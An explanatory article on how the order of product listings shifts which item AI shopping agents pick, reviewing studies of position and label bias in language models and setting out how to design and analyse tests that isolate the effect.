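# How the position of a listing changes which product an AI shopping agent picks

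## What a shopping agent sees and why order should not matter

A shopping agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that receives a buyer's request and some product listings and chooses an item to buy or recommend. Columbia Business School uses the term more broadly for a system that browses, compares and purchases online on a person's behalf, and commercial agents do all of that. However much browsing comes first, the model must eventually choose one product from a handful of listings. Many of the experiments on this choice from 2025 and 2026 find that the same model, given the same request and listings, tends to pick a different product when the order of the listings changes.

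Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) staged one such purchase in a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* An agent shopping for a stapler takes a screenshot of a results page with eight staplers, each shown with a picture, title, price, star rating and number of reviews. The agent is instructed to act as a personal shopping assistant for a buyer who has named no particular requirements, and to use its best judgement about what would work for a typical person. It writes out its reasons, including how each stapler did on the criteria it chose, and puts one in the cart. A buyer would receive the stapler and perhaps a sentence or two explaining the choice.

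### Finding and choosing

That purchase has two steps, finding the candidates and choosing among them. Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* describes a connection that Shopify, whose software runs online stores, opened to AI agents in October 2026. An agent sends search words, the catalogue returns products, and the language model picks from them.

Assistants differ a lot in where they find products. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports an analysis of toy recommendations in which nearly everything Alexa for Shopping suggested came from Amazon's own store, while ChatGPT recommended 24 retailers and Google's AI Mode 37. A toy missing from the results has no position in the list the agent sees, and neither does the product ranked 21st when the agent receives only twenty. Reordering the twenty would not help that product's seller, because the search left the product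 out.

The experiments therefore keep the search results fixed and study how the agent chooses among them. If the agent searched afresh in every trial, the products could change along with their order, and nobody could tell which change had affected the pick. Search Engine Journal's tester ran each search once, saved the top 20 results, and gave the same list to three Claude models almost 2,000 times in all. Allouah and colleagues leave out product-detail pages and deep navigation for a similar reason. These limits make the tests less realistic. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) say in *A Cue's Hidden Price* that their two-product test measures susceptibility under clean conditions and does not predict behaviour in a live shop, where search, reviews and several steps of navigation also play a part.

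### Where "first" is

The tests use three main formats, and "first" means something a little different in each.

In the grid format, the agent works from a screenshot, as in the stapler purchase. Allouah and colleagues arrange eight products in two rows of four. A grid has no single order, because English readers start at the top left but can then go across or down. So the researchers estimate the effects of row and column separately instead of numbering the places from one to eight.

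In a list, the agent gets product data as text, often as JSON, a plain format that labels each value, for example as "price" or "rating". Researchers call this a headless interface because it has no web page or images. The first listing is the one that comes earliest in the text. List length varies by test. Allouah and colleagues use eight products in their headless version, the Shopify test uses twenty, and *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of hotel recommendations, compares four later places with the first. Products in a list often have a number or letter too, so the first listing may also be labelled "number 1", and a model that favours it could be responding to its place or its label.

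The third format offers only two products. Buecheler and colleagues show a pair of cards, each with a name, price, star rating, rating count and description, and ask the model to answer "Left" or "Right". The first option is the card the model sees first. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, also use pairs, but they put each product on its own page in its own browser tab. The first option is then the page the agent views first, and the second is more recent in the agent's history when it decides. A result about "the first option" in one of these set-ups may therefore not hold in the other.

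The buyer's problem does not determine the order of the listings. Eight staplers are the same eight options in any order. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) raises this concern about recommendation systems, where the candidates have no order until someone writes them into a prompt, which has to list them one after another.

### Eight staplers in two orders

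Take eight staplers, A to H, and show them to an agent in two arrangements that differ only in that A and H have traded places. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order one, top row | A | B | C | D |
| Order one, bottom row | E | F | G | H |
| Order two, top row | H | B | C | D |
| Order two, bottom row | E | F | G | A |

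The choice set is the group of listings the agent sees in one trial, here the eight staplers. A slot is a place in the grid, whichever product fills it. Stapler A keeps its price and rating when it moves to another slot, because they belong to the product and not the slot.

One run per order would prove little, because these models usually have some randomness and can change their pick even when the input stays the same. Suppose we run each order 200 times, and the agent picks A in 60 runs under order one and 24 under order two. A's share has fallen from 30% to 12%, though it is the same stapler at the same price. This is a position effect, a change in how often the agent chooses a product caused only by moving the product to another slot. A's order gap is its share of picks when it comes first minus its share when it comes last, which here is 18 percentage points. Moving A also meant moving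 H into the slot A left, so a careful test needs more than these two arrangements.

Primacy is a tendency to favour whatever comes first, and recency is a tendency to favour whatever comes last. Cherep and colleagues cite experiments on human choice that found primacy effects of around 30% with two items on offer, and others that found recency effects.

Position can influence an agent's choice more when the listings differ less in other ways. If stapler A were the only one under the buyer's stated budget, a competent agent should pick it from any slot. If all eight staplers cost about the same, have similar ratings and do the same job, the choice is a near-tie. To create near-ties, Buecheler and colleagues match each pair on price, rating, rating count and specifications. Cherep and colleagues select pairs with equal ratings and, in one condition, also overwrite the prices to match.

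*Advertising to Agents* (2026) studied agents choosing between software tools, whose listings work much like product listings. For one small OpenAI model, the order gap was 72 points when the two listings were identical, 47 points when they were equivalent but worded differently, and zero whenever a hard limit meant that only one tool could do the job. This comparison calls for some caution because it is post hoc, and a second OpenAI model had as large a gap with equivalent listings as with identical ones. Still, it explains why a test made up only of near-ties will show a bigger effect than an agent would show when one product is clearly best.

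If the staplers are truly tied, picking the one in the top left corner doesn't seem to hurt a single buyer. It matters to the sellers, because a random choice would spread sales among them, while a consistent preference for one position sends sales to whoever holds it. Position can also affect the choice when the products are not tied. Search Engine Journal's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* describes a test in which nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google chose from sets of listings that included an obviously fake deal, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price at a quarter of the usual or less. The models bought it 65% of the time when it was listed first and 34% of the time when it was anywhere else.

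### When a ranking deserves some weight

Outside experiments, listings rarely come in random order. Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, notes that online intermediaries put the most relevant products at the top. Eisfeld (2023) found that the travel site Expedia tends to move a hotel down the page when its price is higher. According to Search Engine Journal, Shopify's catalogue ranks products with more reviews higher. It can therefore be sensible for someone who knows nothing about staplers to rely on the shop's knowledge and take the top result.

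The ranking has to reflect something that the listings do not show, though. An agent can already read the price and the review count, so if a stapler ranks first because it has the most reviews, giving it extra credit for ranking first counts the same reviews twice. A ranking could justify extra credit if it used information that only the shop holds, such as how many buyers returned the stapler.

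When an experimenter shuffles the staplers, the top left slot has no connection with returns, reviews or anything else about the product in it. If the agent's picks still depend on the slot, something of no use to the buyer is influencing them. The studies therefore randomise the order or counterbalance it (show every product in every slot equally often). A preference for certain slots counts as an error in these tests, even though it might be defensible on a real results page.

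A defender of the agents could reply that the standard prompts in Allouah and colleagues' shop do not mention that the products are shuffled. A model trained on a lot of text about shopping might reasonably treat a high position as a sign of quality, so the experiment could be penalizing a habit that works in real shops.

This reply is somewhat persuasive, mostly as an explanation of why models prefer the top of what looks like a search results page, but it explains the rest of the evidence much less well. If the models were all applying the rule that shops put good things first, they should all lean the same way. In *Advertising to Agents*, with two neutral listings, the OpenAI models and DeepSeek picked the first slot in 80% to 97% of trials. Claude picked it in only 21%, and no theory of how shops rank products predicts a preference for the second of two listings. The models in Allouah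 and colleagues' grid all favour the top row but favour different columns.

Looking at products takes effort, so human shoppers look at the ones near the top and skip many of the rest. The agents in these tests don't have that reason to favor the top listings. Ursu used a field experiment in which Expedia varied its ranking, and found that rank changed which hotels people looked at but did not affect whether they booked a hotel once they had looked at it. This suggests that order should matter very little to an agent that can see all eight staplers in one screenshot. Clicking on hotels and reading a grid are different activities, so this is only an analogy, but it supports the same conclusion as the argument from shuffling.

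### Who sets the order

The shop or the catalogue sets the order of the listings, not the buyer and usually not the company that made the model. Buecheler and colleagues therefore treat option order as a channel that the platform controls, whereas the seller controls the wording of a listing.

Meta's assistant Muse, for example, has been able to shop at Walmart since November 24, 2026. Muse sends Walmart a shopping list, Walmart returns matching products, and Muse picks from them. Search Engine Journal reports that Walmart has not disclosed how it ranks products for an agent, how many it sends, or whether any are paid placements. In March, Walmart executive Daniel Danker had told investors that when another company's agent connects to Sparky, Walmart's own assistant, Sparky decides which items to show and in what order. He also said that advertisers pay Walmart for sales. But Walmart has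 not confirmed that Muse's requests go through Sparky, so his statements do not prove that advertising affects the list Muse receives.

Shopify mixes what it calls promoted placements into the results it gives some agents, and pays the agent's developer 0.3% of the order when a shopper buys one. Stores can add to that commission, and Shopify gives an example of a product at 1.5%. When Search Engine Journal (2026) read Shopify's documentation in October, it found nothing on whether a larger commission also moves a product up the list. In a press release for a chatbot ad format, Topsort (2026), which sells advertising technology to marketplaces, promises a blend of sponsored and ordinary products "with sponsored placements prioritized". Where placement is for sale, a seller can pay to influence the order of listings, which the platform otherwise controls, and this is worth more to the seller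 if the agent tends to pick products near the top.

Buyers would have difficulty noticing that a listing's position affected the agent's choice. A Muse user can set a spending limit, approve purchases and see what the agent bought, but Walmart has not published any promise to show users every product it returned to the agent. Even the full list would not reveal the effect of order, because the buyer would need to see what the agent picked when the same products were arranged differently. The buyer can also read the agent's stated reason, but in Search Engine Journal's Shopify test, none of the stated reasons included position. Someone who reads that the agent chose stapler A for its 4.7 stars has no reason to suspect that it would have chosen stapler H, which also has 4.7 stars, if H had been in the same position.

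## Place or label: what multiple-choice and ranking tests show

A shopping agent that favours listing number 1 could be responding to its place at the top of the list or to the label "1". An agent that prefers the label would favour whichever listing is numbered 1, even if it were further down the list. Taking the numbers off would not change a preference for the top place, so a tester who confuses the two may fix the wrong thing. Much of the work on telling them apart comes from multiple-choice exams, where the letters A to D create the same problem in every question.

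### Four staplers, four layouts

Suppose two imaginary agents are choosing among four equally good staplers (red, blue, green and black) labeled A to D. One agent always picks the stapler listed first, and the other always picks the one labeled A.

| Layout | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | "First place" agent picks | "Label A" agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting layout | A red | B blue | C green | D black | red | red |
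| Staplers reversed, labels stay put | A black | B green | C blue | D red | black | black |
| Labels reversed, staplers stay put | D red | C blue | B green | A black | red | black |
| Staplers reversed, labels travel with them | D black | C green | B blue | A red | black | red |

The obvious test, reversing the staplers but not the labels, makes both agents switch from red to black, which shows that the arrangement matters but not why. When only the labels are reversed, the first agent stays with red, and the second switches to black because black now has the letter A. The last layout is a useful check because the agents should swap answers, with the first picking black and the second picking red.

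A model that favors the first position but avoids the letter A could show no visible shift when an option is moved to the first position and labeled A, because the two biases cancel out. A list labeled from D to A is also unusual, which might itself affect the model's choice.

Many studies test only whether moving the correct answer changes a model's choice. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four places and found that some models avoided D, but acknowledged that this design could not separate the effect of the letter from the effect of the place. The hotel audit was designed to separate the two effects but did not succeed.

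### Which lean do the exams show?

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions and compared the best and worst scores that reordering the options could produce. The gap for GPT-4 ranged from 13 percentage points on logic puzzles to 53 on abstract algebra, and for InstructGPT it reached 74. The researchers chose the orders knowing the correct answers, so the gap shows how much someone with the answer key could move the score. Using one fixed order for all the questions can't produce a bigger gap, and would normally produce a much smaller one.

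The researchers attribute the effect of order to a model's uncertainty among its top two or three choices. One order-sensitive question asked what most items in shops are even when they are on sale, and offered both "overpriced" and "expensive". When the models were asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, they answered yes for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions. These questions resemble a choice between two products that a model rates almost equally. But the test moved the options and kept the letters in place, so the results don't show whether the models favored a position or a letter.

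In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models to find out whether they favor an answer's place or its label. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, GPT-3.5 scored 74.2% when every correct answer was C and 60.9% when every correct answer was D. To measure the lean, they calculated a model's accuracy when the correct answer was A, B, C and D, and took the standard deviation of the four scores. A model with no lean should score about the same on each letter, so its standard deviation should be near zero.

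For GPT-3.5 the figure was 5.5 points with normal lettering and still 5.1 when the researchers shuffled the letters so that any letter could appear in any place. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its answer. If place had been the main cause, shuffling the letters should have shrunk the figure and removing them should have left it largely unchanged. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the models mainly have a prior preference for certain letters, regardless of the options' content. The remaining preference for certain places was irregular, pronounced in Llama-30B and Falcon-40B but marginal in GPT-3.5.

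A year later, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) got nearly the opposite result in *Unveiling Selection Biases*. They used all the layouts in the stapler table and counted how often a model's answer changed. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 changed 24% of its answers when only the letters were reversed, and 31% when the options were reversed with their letters attached. Across GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro, place mattered more than label in 17 of 18 comparisons. The Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

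The two studies used different versions of GPT-3.5, but their different measures probably explain more of the disagreement. Zheng and colleagues measured only consistent bias towards particular letters or positions, while Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer. A model that changed its answer on a third of the questions, moving up the list as often as down, would look unstable by Wei and colleagues' measure but nearly unbiased by Zheng and colleagues'. Consistent bias matters most to sellers, while buyers have reason to care about any change in the agent's pick.

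Other evidence supports a role for place. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) swapped only the first two options, letters attached, so that the list ran B, A, C, D. The correct answer was always D, yet the models' answers changed, more for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4. It is also uncertain how far the letter results apply to agents that write out their choices, because for open models, Zheng and colleagues measured the probability of each letter as the model's next word. *Look at the Text* (2024) argues that such probabilities may be more sensitive than the answers models write. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, still describes the direction of option bias as disputed.

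### Ranking lists for recommendation

Listwise ranking, in which a model receives all the candidates in one prompt and orders them or chooses among them, is closer to shopping than an exam question with four or five short options and a correct answer. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a person's history of films or video games and 20 candidates for the next one, made up of the person's actual next choice and 19 random items. They put the actual choice at five different places in the list, and the ranking got much worse when that item was near the end. Their prompts numbered the candidates, so an item's label changed whenever its place did.

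Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Utility*, repeated this kind of test with seven models and four datasets, covering beauty products, sports goods, films and music. Accuracy generally fell as the right item moved down the list. The exception was Mistral, a small open model, whose accuracy stayed fairly level on the first three datasets and favoured later places on the music data. The level results don't count for much in Mistral's favour, because a model that chooses almost at random will show little position effect. On those three datasets, it put the right item in its top five for 25% to 33% of users, compared with 25% for random picks.

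Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, measured the whole ranking instead of the fate of one item. They gave Llama 3.3 70B lists of 10, 20 or 30 films or books, then gave it each list in reverse. Their measure, Kendall's tau, takes every pair of items and checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

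Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. For films, the average score fell from 0.67 with 10 candidates to 0.47 with 30. For books, it fell from 0.55 to 0.47. A score of 0.67 means that reversing the list flipped the order of about one pair of candidates in six, and 0.47 means just over one in four.

Some of those flips could come from ordinary randomness in the model's output. A side experiment helps here, because in one condition the researchers left the ten films in a fixed order and ran the prompt repeatedly. The rankings then agreed at 0.90, against 0.63 when the list was in reverse, so randomness accounts for only a modest part of the disagreement. The example prompt also marks each film with a plain dash, which makes it hard to blame a favourite letter or number. (Bito and colleagues also propose a remedy, in which the model selects one item at a time.)

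Their follow-up, *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, eliminated the randomness by reading rankings from the models' probabilities. Three small open models ranked each set of candidates in 20 different orders. With 25 candidates, average agreement between the rankings was only 0.58 to 0.70. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, put items from late in the list into its top five more often than early ones.

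The follow-up also suggests that adding up an agent's picks for each slot is not enough to judge it, because roughly equal totals can hide choices that depend heavily on order. One correction method gave every place in the film list a roughly equal share of the top five, yet agreement between the rankings fell to about 0.12, so each reshuffle of the list produced a nearly unrelated ranking.

The best place can also be partway down the list. *Ranked by Position* (2026) moved one irrelevant film through every place while keeping the other candidates fixed. The film ranked highest when it was listed slightly below the top, and lower when it was listed first or near the bottom. The gap between its best and worst results was about three ranks. A test that compares only the first and last places would miss this pattern.

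### Why a model might weight early or late items

Most language models are transformers, which process text through many layers as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, a token can draw on itself and earlier tokens but not on later ones, a restriction called causal masking. Every later listing can therefore draw on the first. Later tokens also pass on what they took from earlier ones, so the influence of the beginning builds up from layer to layer. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) derived this mathematically and supported it with experiments in which deeper layers strengthened the bias towards the start.

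Two other parts of the design have the opposite effect. Residual connections carry each token's existing information forward to the next layer, which preserves some of the most recent tokens' influence. Positional encodings, which represent where tokens are in relation to each other, often give more weight to nearby tokens. The model produces its answer after the last listing, so the nearby tokens are the ones late in the list. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, combined the three effects and predicted that the beginning and end of a text will often have more influence than the middle.

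The prediction's average error against the measured influence of input tokens was 0.09 across 30 combinations of models and datasets, compared with 0.62 for a theory that left out residual connections. This is good evidence about how much a listing influences the model, but not about whether the model picks it. A listing with more influence could lose because of it, if the model is responding to a poor star rating.

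Causal masking in transformers can't be the whole explanation either. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found better recall of early and late items in Mamba, a type of model that doesn't use the transformer's attention mechanism. The direction of the bias also varies between models with broadly similar designs. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025), for example, found that Qwen favours late positions. Training data alone doesn't seem to explain such differences, since Zheng and colleagues saw no consistent pattern even among models of different sizes from one family with the same training data. They speculated that data, size and training settings interact.

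### Newer models and step-by-step reasoning

The effect has shrunk a lot on exam questions. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct MMLU answer through all four places and recorded the gap between the best and worst scores. GPT-3.5's gap, calculated the same way, was 13.3 points in Zheng and colleagues' test. The table gives the newer results in percentage points, first for direct answers and then for prompts that told the model to think step by step.

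| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Reasoning helped three of these models, made no difference to GPT-5.2 and slightly widened the gap for DeepSeek-V3.2. This is more encouraging than the 2023 result, in which step-by-step prompting barely changed GPT-3.5's bias. The improvement is less reliable outside English. GPT-5.2 had a 20.8-point gap on Chinese questions even with step-by-step prompting.

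The tests by Li and colleagues don't establish that reasoning protects shopping agents from position bias. They call "thinking" models, which generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, nearly immune to the bias, but they tested thinking mode only on two DeepSeek models and used questions with correct answers. If reasoning leads a model to the correct answer, the model will choose it wherever it appears in the list. A choice between two equally good staplers has no correct answer.

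*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning before choosing can increase position bias when the choice is a matter of preference. It estimated the bias of four small models in choices used to measure attitudes to risk. An estimate of zero means no bias, and the sign gives the bias's direction. When the models explained their reasoning first, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2. For Qwen 3 it went from 0.31 to −1.14, so the bias grew and changed direction. Reasoning also generally made the models' choices more deterministic, which may have strengthened slight biases. All four models have only 8 or 9 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the large models behind commercial agents.

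Larger models still show position effects. In *Reasoning to Rank* (2026), DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model, ranked lists of musical instruments and accessories, and it placed the right product noticeably higher when it was listed first than when it was listed 10th or 20th. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared an original machine-learning study design with a version containing a deliberate flaw, and often chose the original in only one of the two orders. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible position effects. When it chose correctly in only one order, its explanation for that choice identified the flaw 92% of the time. It could evidently find the flaw, but whether it acted on it depended on which design came first.

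Some recent tests find very little position bias. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models spread their picks almost evenly across the positions in randomly ordered lists, and appeared to have less position bias than people did. This even spread rules out a strong overall preference for the top of those lists, but as the reranking results show, it doesn't prove that each pick would stay the same if the list were reshuffled.

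## Designing a test that isolates position

A test of position has to track each product across slots as well as count the picks in each slot. The tester fixes the listings and the prompt, chooses which orders to show, runs each order several times, records unusable replies, and then analyses the picks by product and by slot.

### Fixing everything except the order

The tester saves the text, price, rating and picture of every listing, along with the exact wording of the request, and uses the same copies throughout. Each trial starts a new conversation so that the agent cannot see its earlier picks. The model's version matters too. When Allouah and colleagues replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row.

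A test can easily change more than the order by accident. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) tested models on products arranged on shop shelves, and one version presented the shelves as lines of text. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna favoured the top shelf when the text listed it first, but not when the text listed it last. If the text had always listed the shelves from top to bottom, the researchers could have mistaken a preference for early lines for a preference for high shelves.

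### Choosing the orders

The table compares four designs for a list of eight products.

| Design | Number of orders | What it can show | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the list | 2 | Whether this change of order matters | A product's own move from its rivals' moves |
| Swap two products | 2 | The joint effect of their trade | One product's gain from the other's loss |
| Rotate the list | 8 | The average advantage of every slot | A slot's effect from the effect of neighbours |
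| Shuffle for every trial | Up to 40,320 | The average advantage of every slot, with varied neighbours | Small effects from chance, unless there are many trials |

Reversing the list is a quick but rough test. If product A moves from first to last and is picked less often, its new position may be worse, or its closest rival may have moved to a better one. Reversal can also miss a bias completely. In a list of nine, the fifth product stays fifth, so an agent that always picks the fifth item would choose the same product both times. With only two products, though, the original and reversed lists cover every possible order, so the test is fully counterbalanced.

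Rotation extends this to longer lists. The first product goes to the end, everything else moves up one, and the tester repeats this until every product has occupied every slot once. *BayesBench* (2026), which tests how models revise their beliefs as evidence arrives, uses rotation for its multiple-choice questions. It assumes that each slot adds a fixed amount to an option's probability, or takes a fixed amount away:

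probability in a slot = probability without position bias + slot offset

Under this assumption, averaging an option's probability over a full rotation cancels the offsets exactly. A slot's offset is its average probability minus 1/K, where K is the number of options. If the first of eight slots receives 20% of the picks over a full rotation, its offset is 20% − 12.5%, or 7.5 percentage points.

The assumption can't hold everywhere, because a product that already gets 98% of the picks can't gain 7.5 points. Rotation also keeps most neighbours together. B comes right after A in seven of the eight orders, so if the agent picks B more often when it follows A, B will have that advantage in nearly every order.

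Shuffling the listings anew for every trial keeps products from always appearing beside the same neighbours. Allouah and colleagues shuffled their eight products in 500 trials for each product category, so each product appeared in each slot about 62 times. The counts won't be equal, but the differences come from chance and shrink relative to the totals as trials accumulate. Reusing one shuffle for every trial would leave each product in the same slot with the same neighbours.

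If the test varies something besides position, such as a price or a sales claim, that feature must be independent of position. Buecheler and colleagues attached a sales claim to one of two products. They made six calls for each of the four combinations of which product carried the claim and whether that product was listed first or second. Otherwise, the model's preference for a position or a product could be mistaken for an effect of the claim.

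### Repeats and unusable replies

Repeating each order shows how much of the variation in picks is ordinary randomness, which depends partly on a setting called temperature.

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* measured randomness by giving models 108 choice sets five times each, in the same order, with a different random seed each time. Eight of the 11 models in this check made the same pick all five times in every set. A tester would learn almost nothing by running the same order again on such a model, and it would be better to use those trials for new orders or new products. The most variable model repeated its most common pick 81% of the time. For a model like that, the useful comparison is how often the pick changes when the order stays the same versus when the order changes.

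Some replies contain no usable pick because the agent refuses, names a product that isn't listed or ignores the required format. The hotel audit retried up to twice, with a stricter reminder about the format, before recording a failure. Its plan was to report worst-case results for any model that failed more than 5% of the time, but none did. Buecheler and colleagues dropped Amazon's Nova Pro from their main results because 21% of its replies were unusable.

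Leaving out unusable replies can bias a result if they are more common in one order, or more common when the agent would have picked a particular product. Suppose A wins 80% of the usable picks when listed first and 40% when listed second, and 10% of the replies in each order are unusable. The gap among usable picks is 40 points. Across all replies, it would be 26 points if every missing pick had narrowed it and 46 if every one had widened it. With that much missing data, a smaller effect could disappear or reverse. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) swapped two documents on a results page in a test, and missing responses left the direction of the order effect uncertain for one model.

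An agent that refuses to choose may be making a real decision, so the tester should count refusals separately from formatting failures. That study scored "no choice" as not adopting the answer under test, which keeps the trial in the data but lowers the measured share of adoptions.

The number of invalid answers can also change between runs. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which models chose between a human-written and a model-written description. In three runs of about 500 trials each, with the same prompts, GPT-3.5 gave 22, 94 and 142 invalid answers when it judged GPT-4's film summaries. It chose GPT-4's text in 54%, 66% and 70% of its valid answers.

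### Two products, one biased agent

Suppose an agent chooses between products A and B 200 times, with A first in half the trials. (The numbers are invented.)

| Order | Picks of A | Picks of B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 80 | 20 |
| B first | 40 | 60 |

Let p₁ be A's share when it comes first and p₂ its share when it comes second. The results by product are:

pooled share = (p₁ + p₂) / 2 = (80% + 40%) / 2 = 60%

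order gap = p₁ − p₂ = 80% − 40% = 40 percentage points

To analyse the same trials by slot, the tester counts how often the agent picked whichever product came first. That happened 80 times with A and 60 times with B:

first-slot share = first-slot picks / all usable picks = 140 / 200 = 70%

With two products and equal numbers of each order, the first-slot share equals 50% plus half the order gap. An agent unaffected by position would have a first-slot share of 50% with two products, 12.5% with eight and 5% with twenty.

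This agent prefers A and also prefers the first slot. The pooled share alone would reveal only the preference for A, and with a stronger bias it can hide even that. Compare three agents:

| Agent | A's share when first | A's share when second | Pooled share | Order gap | First-slot share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent above | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40 points | 70% |
| Always takes the first item | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points | 100% |
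| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50% |

An agent that always takes the first item has the same pooled share as one that picks at random, so a tester who reports only that share would describe a completely position-driven agent as indifferent between A and B. Buecheler and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, took the first option in about 97% of trials. At equal prices, its pooled share was still between 50% and 57% for seven of the eight sales claims they tried. They concluded that the model was not engaging with the task and left it out of their comparisons between models.

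A weaker position bias moves shares only part of the way towards 50%. Żatuchin separated the pairs in which the same text won in both orders from those in which the same slot did. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions, the same slot won in both orders for 72% of the products. The model's own text won 83% of the pairs in which one text won both times, but only 63% of all valid trials.

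This sorting counts ordinary randomness as a position effect. An agent that picks at random would choose the same slot twice in half of all pairs. Subtracting the share of pairs in which the agent chose the second slot twice from the share in which it chose the first slot twice corrects for this, because random changes are equally likely to add to either share. The difference equals the order gap. For the 80/40 agent, if the runs are independent, the shares are 8% and 48%, so the difference is again 40 points.

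### Measuring slots in longer lists

With more products and several varying features, the tester needs a measure for each slot that averages over everything else. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the mean change in the probability of being chosen that results from changing one randomised feature. For a slot s:

AMCE of s = average share of picks for products in s − average share for products in the comparison slot

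In the two-product example, products in the first slot won 70% of the time and products in the second won 30%, so the AMCE of coming first is 40 percentage points. The hotel audit estimates the AMCE by regression. Each hotel in each trial is scored 1 if the model picked it and 0 if not, and the regression estimates how the score depends on slot, price, rating and the other features. Picking one hotel means rejecting the other four, so the audit treats the five scores from each choice set as one cluster when estimating uncertainty.

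The AMCE is easy to read, but it grows as the products in the choice sets come closer to a tie. A conditional logit, the model Allouah and colleagues use, allows for this by giving each product a score and turning the scores into probabilities. In slightly simplified form, the score of product j in trial i is:

Uᵢⱼ = βₛ + γ ln(priceᵢⱼ) + ηxᵢⱼ + θⱼ + εᵢⱼ

- βₛ is the bonus or penalty for slot s, measured against a comparison slot whose β is set to zero.
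- γ is the effect of the logarithm of price, and is negative if the agent prefers cheaper products.
- xᵢⱼ stands for other features that vary, such as the rating, and η for their effects.
- θⱼ is the product's fixed appeal, which covers its brand, picture and anything else that stays the same.
- εᵢⱼ is random variation, with a distribution (type I extreme value) that leads to the simple formula below.

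If Vᵢⱼ is the score without the random part, the probability that the agent picks j is:

P(j) = exp(Vᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Vᵢₖ)

The sum runs over every product k in the choice set. Raising one product's score by β multiplies its odds of being picked by exp(β). A slot bonus of 0.9 multiplies the odds by about 2.5. This raises a 10% chance of being picked to 21%, but a 90% chance only to 96%.

For the 80/40 agent, the logit gives A an advantage of 0.49 over B and the first slot a bonus of 0.90. Without the slot bonus, the agent would choose A 62% of the time, slightly more than A's pooled share of 60%. The figures differ because *BayesBench* treats slot effects as additions to probabilities, whereas the logit treats them as additions to scores. Buecheler and colleagues therefore describe their pooled results as behaviour when both orders are equally common, rather than as a preference free of position.

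The logit model assumes that a slot gives the same bonus to any product that fills it, and that a third product does not affect the relative odds of the other two. A tester can check the first assumption by fitting the model to each product category separately.

### Putting a price on a slot

The price-equivalent of a slot is the price rise that would cancel its advantage. A rise by a factor of L changes the score by γ ln(L), which is negative. Setting that against the slot bonus and solving for L gives:

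price-equivalent = exp(βₛ / −γ) − 1

If the 80/40 agent's γ were −2, the first of two identical products could cost exp(0.90 / 2) − 1, or about 57%, more than the second and still win half the picks. If A moved from second to first, its price would have to rise to about two and a half times the old one to bring its share back down from 80% to 40%, because the move also pushes B out of the top slot. In a list of twenty, the effect of displacing one rival would be much smaller.

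Buecheler and colleagues find the price-equivalent of the first slot without fitting a logit. They show two identical products, raise the price of the first in steps and note where its share falls to half. Both methods require the tester to vary price independently of slot and the agent to respond sensibly to price. The hotel audit divides the AMCE of the first slot by the effect of one extra dollar, which gives the slot a dollar value only if higher prices consistently reduce a hotel's chance of being picked. Two of the models Buecheler and colleagues tested still favoured the first product when it cost 80% more. This may mean that a model barely responds to price, so the price-equivalent should appear alongside the order gap.

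### How many products, not just how many trials

Any share from a limited number of trials has some sampling error. For an order gap with n usable trials in each order, the standard error is:

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

With 100 trials in each order, the 80/40 agent's gap has a standard error of 6.3 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 28 to 52 points. More trials will narrow the interval, but it will still describe only how the agent treats A and B, not how it would treat untested products.

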